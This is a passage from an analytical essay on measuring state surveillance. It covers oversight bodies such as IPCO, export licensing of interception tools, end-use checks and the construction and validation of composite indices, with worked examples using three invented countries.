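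Comparing an overseer's staff numbers and budget with its workload shows whether it can keep up. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, while communications data applications had risen from 226,383 in 2020 to 329,098 in 2024. (The text of its annual report gives the increase as 31.5 percent, but these figures, from a table in the report, imply 45 percent.) IPCO warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower decisions.

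Technical expertise is harder to count but can decide a case. Two of the TIB's three members have judicial experience, and the third is a technical expert. In 2025 the board rejected a hacking request from the Dutch military intelligence service because the request left out technical risks that the board knew about. A board without that knowledge might have approved it. IPCO has a panel of outside technology experts who join some inspections. In 2024 IPCO began identifying AI tools that agencies use to prepare applications or analyse the data they collect. An index could record whether technical specialists take part in decisions, and whether inspectors can examine the software and its logs or only see a presentation.

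Overseers also need access to documents. After an inspection in November 2023, the Foreign Office refused to show IPCO documents cited in the Foreign Office's own applications for overseas operations. The foreign secretary confirmed the refusal in July 2024, and his successor released the documents in September after a formal demand. This was the first time any authority had refused the commissioner a document. A count of refusals would not show that this one lasted about ten months and concerned some of the most secret powers that IPCO oversees. An index should record how long each refusal lasted and whether the overseer could force disclosure.

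### Errors, remedies and stopped systems

A published error report is a good sign even when it lists many errors. MI5 reported 143 errors to IPCO in 2023 and 203 in 2024. The increase came from errors involving bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest. These errors rose from 43 to 113 because MI5 had begun auditing its staff's searches more closely, and most were typing mistakes. Its other errors fell from 100 to 90. An index that penalised MI5 for the higher total would discourage other agencies from looking for mistakes.

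Better detection does not always explain a rise in reported errors, however. The National Crime Agency reported 47 errors in handling intercepted material, up from 18. The agency's own investigations uncovered some of them, but IPCO also found failures in training and in following guidance, and the commissioner called the trend a matter of "substantial concern". Error counts should therefore come with the number of records checked, how the errors were detected and how serious each one was.

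The number of remedies depends heavily on the legal threshold for granting one. British law requires the commissioner to tell a person about an error only if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024 IPCO found no errors that met this test. It investigated nine potentially serious ones, in which police trying to help someone in crisis had gone to the wrong address, but decided that the people there had not suffered enough harm. People may therefore have been wronged that year even though IPCO notified nobody under this rule. People who never learn that an agency watched them also have little reason to complain, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of good conduct.

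An overseer can find a violation without providing a remedy. In four cases in 2025, the TIB ruled that a service had wrongly used the emergency procedure, which lets surveillance begin before the board reviews it. The board attached no consequences to these rulings. An index should separate findings of unlawful conduct from orders to delete data, compensate someone or end an operation.

Systems that have been shut down are the most visible result of oversight, though a high number may mean either that overseers are strict or that agencies often break the law. Researchers should check that a system was actually switched off and, as the Prague case shows, that it stayed off. MI5 found that it had failed to disconnect a covert camera after the permission for it ended, and a review then found ten more cases of cameras running too long or permissions cancelled late. A register of expired permissions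 would have listed surveillance as finished while some of the cameras were still taking pictures.

### Existing comparisons of law and oversight

The closest existing work on intelligence oversight is *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a series of studies by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights published in 2015, 2017 and 2023. The studies describe each member state's laws, its oversight bodies and their powers, and the remedies open to individuals, but they do not score countries. Coders could use these descriptions to answer many of the seven questions for intelligence services, though not for ordinary police. For the 2017 study, researchers also interviewed more than 70 people in seven countries, including overseers, lawyers and campaigners. The interviews provide evidence about practice, but this evidence relies partly on overseers' accounts of their own work, and the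 researchers did not recheck individual surveillance decisions.

The AI and Democratic Values Index covers many more countries but is much less specific about surveillance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research organisation, ranked 80 countries on their AI policies and practices. It scored them on questions such as whether a country has endorsed international AI principles, lets the public take part in policymaking and has an independent body to oversee AI. Some questions cover whether a government has put its commitments into effect, but a country's total does not depend on audits of police searches or on how often judges refuse them.

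In the index's 2026 results, for example, the United States ranked in the middle, perhaps helped by state laws, according to *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026). State laws can matter a great deal to residents, but a state law on AI in hiring would not limit federal agents' use of facial recognition. Someone studying surveillance should therefore use the country reports to find relevant laws and leave out the overall rank.

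The Global Index on Responsible AI, first published in 2024, scores 138 countries on 19 topics. Local researchers collect evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work by organisations outside government. Recording actions separately from frameworks improves on counting laws. But an action can be a training programme or a public consultation, so a government could improve its score while its police continued to run facial recognition searches without anyone's approval.

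## What export licences and end-use checks can add

Another country's export licence records may cover a police force that publishes nothing about its surveillance. If the force buys equipment abroad, the seller may need a licence, and the authority that issues it will know the product, the buyer and the stated purpose. Adoption counts seldom include the buyer or the stated purpose.

### One system and its paperwork

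Circles is a surveillance company based in Bulgaria and affiliated with NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. It makes Pixcell, a portable device that intercepts calls, messages and internet data from particular mobile phones. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) describes official licensing records from 2018 to 2023 for Pixcell and three other Circles products. The licences covered 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Mexico, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. The clients included intelligence services, police forces, regional governments and private companies.

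A system like Pixcell can leave a record at each stage from application to use, but outsiders rarely see more than totals.

| Stage | Record | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Exporter, product, buyer, country, stated purpose | Number of applications |
| Risk assessment | Officials' notes on the buyer and its human rights record | Nothing |
| Decision | A licence or a refusal | Totals |
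| Delivery | Customs papers, or perhaps nothing if the buyer downloads software | Trade data for some goods |
| Later checks | An inspector's findings, if anyone inspects | Totals, in some countries |
| Use | Logs that the buyer keeps | Nothing |

The purpose stated in an application can be very broad. The Bulgarian records describe another Circles product, Landmark, as software for "conducting intelligence operations, based on the location of mobile subscribers", which could mean following a drug trafficker or a journalist.

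Officials then assess the risk. EU governments have agreed to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for internal repression. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, although the Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined whether the goods might be misused and that "no such risk was identified". Without the file, outsiders can't tell whether the officials had reassuring evidence about this buyer or had hardly looked.

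Each Bulgarian licence was valid for one year, so a single three-year project could need three. Anyone counting the licences should therefore check for renewals.

A licence also doesn't prove delivery, because the sale may fall through. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the Bulgarian records do not show whether Circles shipped anything. It was less careful in a report a month earlier, when it treated similar data as proof that companies had exported surveillance technology to Azerbaijan and Rwanda. Researchers should record such cases as "licensed", and as "delivered" only when a contract, a customs record or the device itself confirms it.

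The buyer is not always the final user. Bulgaria also licensed exports to NSO Group in Israel, which sells to other governments, so a licence to export to Israel may be poor evidence of what the Israeli police use.

### Which products need a licence

Most of these licensing rules start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 governments agree on common lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added intrusion software and systems for monitoring internet networks to the lists. The arrangement is not legally binding, and each government decides how to enforce the lists.

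The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation makes such a list binding on all member states. The list covers six types of surveillance product: telecommunications interception systems (such as Pixcell), internet surveillance systems, intrusion software, communication monitoring software, tools for breaking encryption, and some forensic tools. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls these "single-use" products because they are designed specifically for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have been unwilling to list products that also have civilian uses.

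Article 5 of the regulation, known as the catch-all clause, is meant to cover unlisted surveillance products. It can apply in two ways:

- The authorities tell an exporter that its product is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The exporter then needs a licence.
- The exporter is "aware" that the product is intended for such a use. It must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence.

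The second route has a higher threshold. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an exporter is aware only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse; a possibility is not enough. The guidelines also say that exporters can't remain passive, and they list warning signs to look for, such as reports that someone has misused a similar product.

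A city's facial recognition network would probably fall outside the clause. The regulation covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance using data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the guidelines, cameras filming people in public spaces do not qualify. Software that analyses stored video could qualify, but only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance. SIPRI doubts that software fed by visible street cameras would meet that test.

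The guidelines accept that surveillance in public can be covert if the authorities use the data for purposes people don't know about. Passengers may know that a metro has cameras for safety, for example, but not that the police use them to find protesters. The guidelines also allow that a system combining cameras with AI might qualify even though the cameras alone would not. An exporter could reasonably read these passages either way, which may help explain why SIPRI found in October 2024 that the clause had been little used.

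The United States also applies human rights criteria to exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, requires licences for certain "crime control" products. It generally favours approval unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the product to violate human rights. The bureau can also put a foreign company or agency on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions May Be Imposed for Human Rights Violations* describes a rule that added 11 entities to the list and confirmed that human rights violations are grounds for listing.

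In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed two new controls on facial recognition technology, along with restrictions on exports to foreign security agencies. These proposals have no legal force until the bureau issues a final rule, so a coder should check the current control list before recording facial recognition as controlled. American policy has since turned towards promoting AI exports. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for exporting American AI hardware, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, 2026).

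### What the EU publishes

The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) gives the newest EU licensing figures, which are for 2024. Exporters submitted 320 licence applications to sell surveillance products to 71 destinations. Of these, 233 were for interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
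| Licences issued | 330 | 293 |
| Refusals | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The fall of 1.5 percentage points in the refusal rate does not show that governments became more lenient, because there were so few refusals that the difference could easily be due to chance. The rate also leaves out exporters who expected a refusal and never applied.

The figures reveal little about any particular buyer because of how the Commission chose to collect and publish them. Under its separate data guidelines, published in January 2024, member states list applications by product in one table and by destination in another, and the Commission publishes decisions only as totals for the whole EU. Suppose a member state reports three applications for interception systems and two for intrusion software, with four for Ghana and one for Jordan. A reader could not tell which product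 the Jordan application covered, or whether it was approved.

Approvals can be inferred, even roughly, only for the destinations with the most applications. Exporters submitted 27 more applications than governments approved, so a country with 40 applications would have received at least 13 approvals. This assumes that the decisions and applications concern the same cases, although some 2024 decisions may have been about 2023 applications. Few countries are likely to have that many applications, since the average is between four and five per destination.

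The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these products that fuller tables might identify them. That concern is fair where a country has only one exporter, but withholding the fuller tables hides information that the regulation was meant to make public. Publishing the combined table two or three years late would reduce the commercial harm and still be useful for an index.

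Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission, and seven provided it. Most of the others refused or said they had reported no such exports. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, some of the largest exporters, were among those that did not release their data. The Polish licences for Rwanda became known only because Poland had applications for a single type of product and had refused none, so the product could be matched to the destination.

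The EU data can also show zero applications for a type of tool that companies are exporting. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reports that member states recorded no applications for forensic tools in 2024. Yet trade data cited by Human Rights Watch show that MSAB, a Swedish company whose tools extract data from locked phones, exported to India every year from 2023. The zero reflects the EU's definition, which the Swedish regulator said may exclude such tools because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance.

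### Checks after delivery

End-use monitoring, in which an exporting state checks who holds an item and what they use it for, is much more developed for weapons than for surveillance technology. The EU's annual report records 1,353 compliance audits in 2024 across all dual-use goods but gives no figure for checks on foreign users.

The US State Department checks on buyers of American defence equipment through a programme called Blue Lantern. Officials may check a deal before approving the licence, before shipment or after delivery. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that officials began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in the 2025 fiscal year and closed more than 350. They judged 27 percent of the closed cases unfavourable. The same firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* puts the share for the year before at more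 than a third.

| Leading causes of an unfavourable result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about the foreign party, or unreliability | 27 | 29 |
| Could not confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 10 | 20 |
| Could not confirm that the foreign party exists | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The lower rate suggests that buyers' behaviour improved, but refusals to cooperate rose by more than two-thirds. A buyer who refuses to cooperate may be hiding something much worse than poor storage, so an index should report the causes separately. (The 2025 causes add up to 118, although only about 95 cases were unfavourable, so some cases must have had more than one.)

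These rates do not apply to all buyers, because officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose cases. Regional rates are also unstable. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 17 to 50 percent, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the checks begun in 2025.

The five causes in the table do not include the buyer using the equipment against the wrong people. An inspector who finds missiles with the right serial numbers in the right depot has learned most of what they need to know, because a missile still in storage has not been fired at anyone. A Pixcell device in a locked police garage could pass the same inspection even if officers had used it the day before to identify everyone at a protest. Surveillance software may have no physical location to check.

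To find out whom the device had been used to watch, an inspector would need its log and the court orders that authorised its use. The inspector could pick 50 interceptions at random and look for a court order matching each one. This would be more like auditing a police force than checking an inventory, and few governments would let foreign officials do it.

The US government has struggled to enforce end-use rules even for weapons. Buyers agree to rules on how they use, transfer and secure equipment they receive from the government. The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the State Department relies mainly on the Defense Department to spot violations. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might be violations. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019, and could not show that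 it had decided whether most known incidents met the legal criteria for reporting. The Intercept (2025) reports that defence staff overseas told the auditors they used "professional judgment" to decide what to pass on.

Tracking the equipment has worked better. Early reviews criticised gaps in how the United States tracked sensitive weapons in Ukraine, and later ones found marked improvement after it added staff and expanded its checks. Ukraine also had strong reasons to cooperate, which a government that spies on its critics lacks.

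A check can also go out of date when the government changes. Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, uses 335 Huawei cameras that alert the authorities to people on a wanted list. After the 2021 coup, the military government removed protections against surveillance without a warrant, according to *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022). An inspector who counted the cameras before and after the coup would have found no difference. The law can also limit how cameras are used. The French town of Valenciennes did not use all the features of its 240 Huawei cameras because French law banned real-time facial recognition.

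### Logs and remote locks as a condition of sale

*Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy*, a Federation of American Scientists essay based on more than 40 interviews, suggests developing built-in software that continuously shows how customers use surveillance technology and locks it if they misuse it. Such features might eventually become a standard condition of export.

For Pixcell, the exporting government could require a tamper-proof log of every interception, recording the date, operator and court order number. An independent auditor would check a sample each year, and the government would renew the licence only if the auditor was satisfied. The licence's expiry would not stop a device already in use, so the contract would also have to let the seller withhold updates or switch the device off.

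The log would be dangerous because it would list the people a police force was watching. A foreign company or intelligence service that obtained it could warn suspects or find exiles. To avoid this, an inspector in the buyer's country could keep the full log and send the exporter only totals and a signed report. But the inspector would have to be independent, which is least likely in the countries of most concern.

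Misuse is also hard to recognise from a log if officers enter vague reasons, as American police often do for number-plate searches. Recording a court order number in the log helps only if the courts are independent.

A remote lock has more serious drawbacks. It could shut the system down while police are searching for a kidnapped child. Hackers might trigger it, and an exporting government could threaten to use it in an unrelated trade dispute. A buyer worried about any of this could keep the system offline or choose a supplier that doesn't require a lock.

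Manufacturers have their own reason to resist collecting logs. Under Article 5, a company has to notify the authorities once it is aware of intended misuse, and with logs it would become aware far more often. A company that collected them voluntarily would take on duties that its competitors avoided, so the condition would have to apply to every exporter.

A modest version still seems worth trying for products already on the control list. The EU grants only about 300 licences a year, to few exporters, so regulators could begin by requiring yearly totals of people targeted and the right to audit a sample. They could wait to require remote locks until they had seen how often buyers refused an audit. For an index, the totals alone would be more useful than the licences, because they would measure how intensively the products are used.

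### Suppliers and refusals

Licence records cover very little of what the AIGS index counts. Most AI cameras and facial recognition software are not on the control lists, and China, the largest supplier in Feldstein's 2019 index, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Supply chains are also hard to trace, since American companies make much of the hardware inside other countries' surveillance systems. Peterson and Hoffman conclude that this lack of transparency makes it unclear how well export controls are working.

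An index that scored countries by their licences would penalise those that buy from Europe. Suppose two governments each buy ten interception systems. The first buys eight from the EU and two from China, while the second buys two from the EU and eight from China. If all the EU sales have licences and the Chinese ones leave no public record, the first government will appear to have four times as many systems as the second.

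Refusals are even harder to use, because they depend on the exporter's politics as well as the buyer's conduct. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions, so one state could approve a buyer that another had refused. Governments may also be more lenient with allies. And if officials refuse a licence because a country has a poor human rights record, treating the refusal as further evidence of abuse would count that record twice.

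The number of unfavourable results from end-use checks also depends on how many checks are made. An American executive order of February 2026 calls for a review of enhanced end-use monitoring for sensitive defence equipment, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*. If the review led to fewer checks, that number could fall without any change in what buyers did.

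Licences are most useful as evidence about individual deals. For each deal, a dataset could list the product, buyer, stated purpose, licensing decision and proof of delivery. Researchers could then compare the dates with those of known abuses. For example, Bulgaria's licences for Azerbaijan can be compared with forensic evidence of spyware attacks on journalists there. A refused application also has some value because it suggests that a buyer wanted the product.

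China's draft export controls of October 2026 are unlikely to fill the gap. They would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives examples such as large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents for defence and core government work, and designs for advanced AI chips. Neither these examples nor the summaries in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) mention facial recognition, cameras or other surveillance products.

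Some surveillance systems could still fall under the controls indirectly. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of AI models containing restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. A police platform might therefore need permission if it ran such a model on a foreign government's own servers, but might not if it sent its queries to a server in China. Because the stated aim is to protect China's national security and core technologies, officials might license a police platform without assessing whom the police would watch.

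## Combining the measures and testing the result

Anyone who has measured adoption, intensity of use, abuse, legal constraint and oversight must decide whether to publish five separate scores for each country (a profile) or combine them into one composite score.

The best case for a composite is practical. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that the public often finds one number easier to interpret than many separate indicators. Supporters also argue that a single score attracts journalists and, through them, policymakers. Readers who want an overall judgement will form one from a profile anyway, using weights that nobody else can check, whereas critics can examine a published formula.

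The best reason to stop at a profile, also given in the handbook, is that a composite may hide serious failings in one dimension and make it harder to work out what to fix. Opponents of composites object mainly that the weights are arbitrary. A US National Academies committee that reviewed democracy indicators found problems with aggregation, among other things, and favoured separate measures for different parts of democracy. The objection to arbitrary weights is especially strong for surveillance, because nobody knows how to weigh the number of cameras against a missing court order.

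In 2002 Munck and Verkuilen assessed the main datasets on democracy at three stages: conceptualisation (defining what an index is about), measurement (scoring each part) and aggregation (combining the scores). They found important weaknesses in even the best indices. Neglecting the concept can make the rest of the work useless. In *Measuring Democratic Governance*, Munck criticises the Millennium Challenge Account, an American aid programme meant to favour democracies, because its method for choosing countries did not capture democracy and so could not guarantee that the chosen countries were democratic.

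A composite surveillance index has the same weakness if its maker hasn't decided whether it measures how closely a government watches people or how badly it wrongs them.

### Three countries and four rankings

Three invented countries show how much the result depends on the formula. Arvenia is a rich democracy whose police have all four technologies in the 2022 AIGS index. They log about 2,000 face searches a year per 100,000 residents, and courts can stop unlawful ones. An audit of a random sample suggests that about 4 of the 2,000 fail the human rights tests.

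Beldor is a poor autocracy with one facial recognition system. A leaked log shows only 20 searches a year per 100,000 residents, but 18 of them were for critics of the government, and no effective law or outside body restrains the police. Corvia is a middle-income country with three of the technologies, a vague law and a weak inspectorate. Its police publish no logs, and nobody has audited their searches.

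The scores below run from 1 to 10, and higher is better for residents. A country loses two points from its adoption score for each technology it has. The other scores are illustrative.

| | Arvenia | Beldor | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Intensity of use | 3 | 9 | Unknown |
| Abuse | 7 | 1 | Unknown |
| Legal constraint | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Oversight | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Corvia's two missing scores need values before any formula will work. For now, each is set to the average of the other two countries' scores on that measure, which gives 6 for intensity and 4 for abuse. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five scores divided by five, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product.

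| Rule | Arvenia | Beldor | Corvia | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption count (fewer is better) | 4 | 1 | 3 | Beldor, Corvia, Arvenia |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Arvenia, Beldor, Corvia |
| Geometric mean | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 | Arvenia, Corvia, Beldor |
| Worst score | 2 | 1 | 3 | Corvia, Arvenia, Beldor |

The four rules each produce a different ranking. The adoption count puts Arvenia last because it covers only what the police own. The arithmetic mean puts Beldor just above Corvia because Beldor's scores of 8 for having few systems and 9 for seldom using them offset its very low scores on everything else. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, so it puts Beldor below Corvia, whose scores are all mediocre.

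The worst-score rule puts Corvia first for a bad reason, even though it sounds like the strictest rule. Arvenia's worst score is for adoption, so its result depends only on how many technologies its police own, and its courts don't count. Corvia's lead also depends on a guessed score for abuse. If the true score were 1, Corvia would fall behind Arvenia.

The two means and the worst score belong to one family, as da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, explain. With equal weights, the general formula for n scores is

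composite = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the worst score. The lower p is, the less a good score can make up for a bad one, so publishing p shows readers how much compensation an index allows.

With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole composite zero, so the scale here starts at 1. In a test on ten invented countries, da Silva Vieira and colleagues included one with the worst environmental scores and another with the worst health, education and income scores. Both got zero and tied for last, which hid the difference between them.

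The direction of the scale can also change the ranking. Many surveillance indices give higher scores to more surveillance. Subtracting each score in the example from 11 produces such a scale, and the geometric means become 4.4 for Arvenia, 5.6 for Beldor and 6.9 for Corvia. Lower is better on this scale, so Beldor is ahead of Corvia again. This happens because low scores pull the geometric mean down, and Beldor's low scores are now those for its few systems and searches.

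### Should oversight offset abuse?

Suppose Arvenia's police begin searching for government critics and the country's abuse score falls from 7 to 1, the same as Beldor's. If its other scores stay the same, Arvenia still ranks above Beldor on both the arithmetic mean (4.6 to 4.2) and the geometric mean (3.4 to 2.7). Good laws and courts keep Arvenia ahead, even though its police now behave as badly as Beldor's.

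*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of six composite indicators, explains that the ratio of two weights in a weighted average determines how large a gain on one measure is needed to offset a loss on the other. With equal weights, one point gained on oversight offsets one point lost on abuse, however bad the abuse already is. With a geometric mean, the gain needed grows as abuse gets worse. If a country scores 9 on oversight and 3 on abuse, offsetting a small loss on abuse takes a gain on oversight about three times as large.

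Munck argues that index makers need to justify their choice between letting good scores compensate for bad ones and treating each component as a necessary condition. Letting oversight compensate has some merit. Strong overseers uncover abuses that would stay hidden under weaker oversight, so giving credit for oversight would partly offset the worse scores that result from better detection. Strong overseers can also order remedies and make future abuse less likely.

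But it is better to correct for differences in detection within the abuse score itself, by auditing random samples of searches in each country. Coders can record remedies there too. Researchers should count oversight when forecasting next year's abuses, but they should not let it offset abuse in an index of present conduct, because an inspectorate's good reports do not help a journalist whose phone the police have already searched unlawfully.

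A very good score for oversight alongside a very bad one for abuse may also mean there is a problem with the data. The coders may have scored the overseer's formal powers rather than how it used them, or the abuse may have happened before a reform. Reporting the scores as a profile instead of an average lets readers see the contradiction.

If an index must have a composite, a cap would limit how far other scores can offset a low abuse score. The maker could leave out adoption and intensity, average the other three scores, and cap the result at the abuse score. Arvenia averages 8 but has an abuse score of 7, so it would get 7, and Beldor would get 1. If Arvenia's abuse score fell to 1, its composite would too. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend publishing results both with and without such a threshold. They also advise giving a country that fails a threshold the lowest score instead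 of removing it from the ranking, because removal would give some countries a reason to fail deliberately.

### Corvia's missing scores

Filling Corvia's blanks with averages was convenient, but other treatments give very different results.

| Treatment of the blanks | Intensity | Abuse | Arithmetic mean | Corvia's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records, entered as zero searches and zero abuses | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | First |
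| Average of the other two countries | 6 | 4 | 4.0 | Last |
| Full range of possible scores | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 2.4 to 6.0 | Anywhere from first to last |

Entering zeros moves Corvia ahead of Arvenia, which has good records and publishes them. Entering the average is less cautious than it looks, because it means assuming, with no evidence about Corvia, that the country lies halfway between an open democracy and a dictatorship whose log someone happened to leak.

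Filling gaps with averages is also likely to mislead in a real index. Munck, Møller and Skaaning note in *Conceptualization and Measurement* that information is often unavailable for poor countries and autocracies. An index maker can check for this pattern by comparing countries that have abuse data with those that don't, using other variables such as press freedom or income. If the countries without abuse data have weaker courts and a less free press, giving them the average of the other countries probably makes their records look better than they are.

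The range is the best treatment, and it still lets us conclude that Arvenia scores higher than Beldor on both means, whatever the truth about Corvia. The range also shows how much new evidence would help. If an audit put Corvia's abuse score between 2 and 4, its arithmetic mean would lie between 2.6 and 4.8. Corvia would then certainly rank below Arvenia, but it could still rank above or below Beldor.

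Defining more clearly what the composite should measure helps even more than the audit. If it is meant to measure how well a country protects its residents from wrongful surveillance, it can leave out adoption and intensity. The arithmetic mean of the other three scores is 8.0 for Arvenia, 1.3 for Beldor and between 2.3 and 5.3 for Corvia. Whatever Corvia's abuse score turns out to be, the arithmetic and geometric means both rank Arvenia first, Corvia second and Beldor third. With the cap, Corvia's score lies between 1 and 5.3, so Corvia could tie with Beldor but not fall below it. Most of the disagreement between the formulas came from treating purchases and searches as harms in themselves.

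This ranking depends on Corvia's slightly better scores for law and oversight. If the law is not followed in practice, Corvia may be no safer than Beldor, so coders would have to check how the police apply it.

### Tests of the finished measure

A new index should not be trusted just because its scores match those of older ones. Munck and colleagues cite research showing that prominent democracy measures are not interchangeable, despite correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Statistical estimates of error also depend on assumptions. *Rival Strategies of Validation* (Seawright and Collier 2014) describes two analyses of Freedom House's democracy ratings, one of which estimated the error at about 7 percent and the other at 15 to 20 percent. Five other tests would be more informative for a surveillance index.

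**Agreement between independent coders.** Two people should code the same cases without seeing each other's answers, ideally with the country names removed. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading when abuses are rare. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 cases as abuses, but they pick only two of the same ones. They agree on those two and on 82 cases that neither marked, so their agreement is 84 percent. Two people marking 10 cases each at random would agree on about 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

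kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so these coders need clearer questions. Even a high kappa wouldn't rule out an error that both coders share.

Changing the weights shows how stable the ranking is. Adoption and intensity together carry 40 percent of the weight in the five-score arithmetic mean. Suppose that combined weight changes, with the two scores still weighted equally and the other three sharing the rest equally. Arvenia stays ahead of Beldor until the combined weight passes 53 percent, but Beldor's narrow lead over Corvia disappears if it falls below 36 percent. An index could reasonably rank Arvenia above Beldor, but it should list Beldor and Corvia as tied.

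da Silva Vieira and colleagues tried 17 methods on their ten invented countries and recommend publishing the range of ranks each country gets under defensible choices. Thirteen of the other 16 methods gave rankings similar to the arithmetic mean's, with correlations of 0.88 or more, and changing the weights mattered about as much as changing the formula. The biggest departures came from methods that let the data choose the weights. One of these, principal component analysis, looks for the pattern that explains most of the variation between countries. It ranked first the country with the worst carbon emissions and material footprint, because it had given the environmental scores negative weights.

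The same could happen with surveillance. If countries with strong courts also tend to own many cameras, the method might count the cameras in their favor. Munck and colleagues distinguish indicators that all reflect one underlying quantity from indicators that each define part of a concept. Abuse, constraint and oversight define different parts, so their correlations don't show how much each should count.

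The choice of formula also affects later research. *Should We Care (More) About Data Aggregation* (2019) built several democracy indices and found that the formula systematically changed the values for regimes at the top and bottom of the scale, which in turn changed the results of regressions. Publishing the separate scores lets other researchers check whether their findings hold under a different formula.

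**Little correlation with income once abuse is held constant.** Wealth is a confounder, so an index could look accurate just because it tracks wealth. The partial correlation between the index and income, holding abuse constant, is

(r₁ − r₂r₃)/√((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)),

where r₁ is the correlation between the index and income, r₂ between the index and independently audited conduct, and r₃ between income and audited conduct. Let r₂ be 0.7 and r₃ be 0.6. If r₁ is 0.5, the partial correlation is only 0.14, so most of the link with income reflects better conduct in richer countries. If r₁ is 0.8, it is 0.67, and the index is largely measuring wealth. A moderate remainder isn't always an error, because courts and inspectors cost money. The test is therefore strictest for the abuse score on its own, where income should explain almost nothing once audited conduct is known.

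An index should rank well-documented cases correctly, so before calculating any scores, its maker should write down pairs of cases whose order is already clear. Comparing Denmark with Saudi Arabia is too easy a test, because almost any measure of freedom would separate them. Comparing one country at different times is harder. Poland's use of Pegasus peaked in 2021, so its yearly spyware score should be worst for that year. A score for lawful use at Prague airport should be worse for mid-2025, when the police ran facial recognition without the required court approval, than for January 2026, when the system was off.

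Researchers have checked democracy indices in a similar way. Seawright and Collier cite a team that used detailed knowledge of Central American countries to reassess those countries' scores in international datasets. They also report the criticism that focusing on what is distinctive about a few countries can obscure how they compare with the rest. The pairs should therefore cover different regions, income levels and regime types.

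The index should also be tested on how well it predicts evidence that was not used to build it. The maker should freeze the scores, then wait for new court findings and victim disclosures about the years the scores cover. Suppose new disclosures name 10 of 50 countries, which gives 400 pairs of one named and one unnamed country. If the named country had the worse abuse score in 300 of those pairs, the index ranked 75 percent correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing. If regime type alone ranked 74 percent correctly, the index added almost no predictive value.

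Disclosures are biased too, since Beldor's courts will never rule against its police. The fairest test would compare countries with similar press freedom, using evidence that doesn't depend on their own institutions, such as a list of spyware victims from a foreign lawsuit. A good result would still be more convincing than nomological validation, which checks whether a new measure reproduces a relationship that researchers already accept. For surveillance, the obvious relationship to check is that autocracies abuse it more, but that is one of the claims the index is supposed to test.

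### What different readers need

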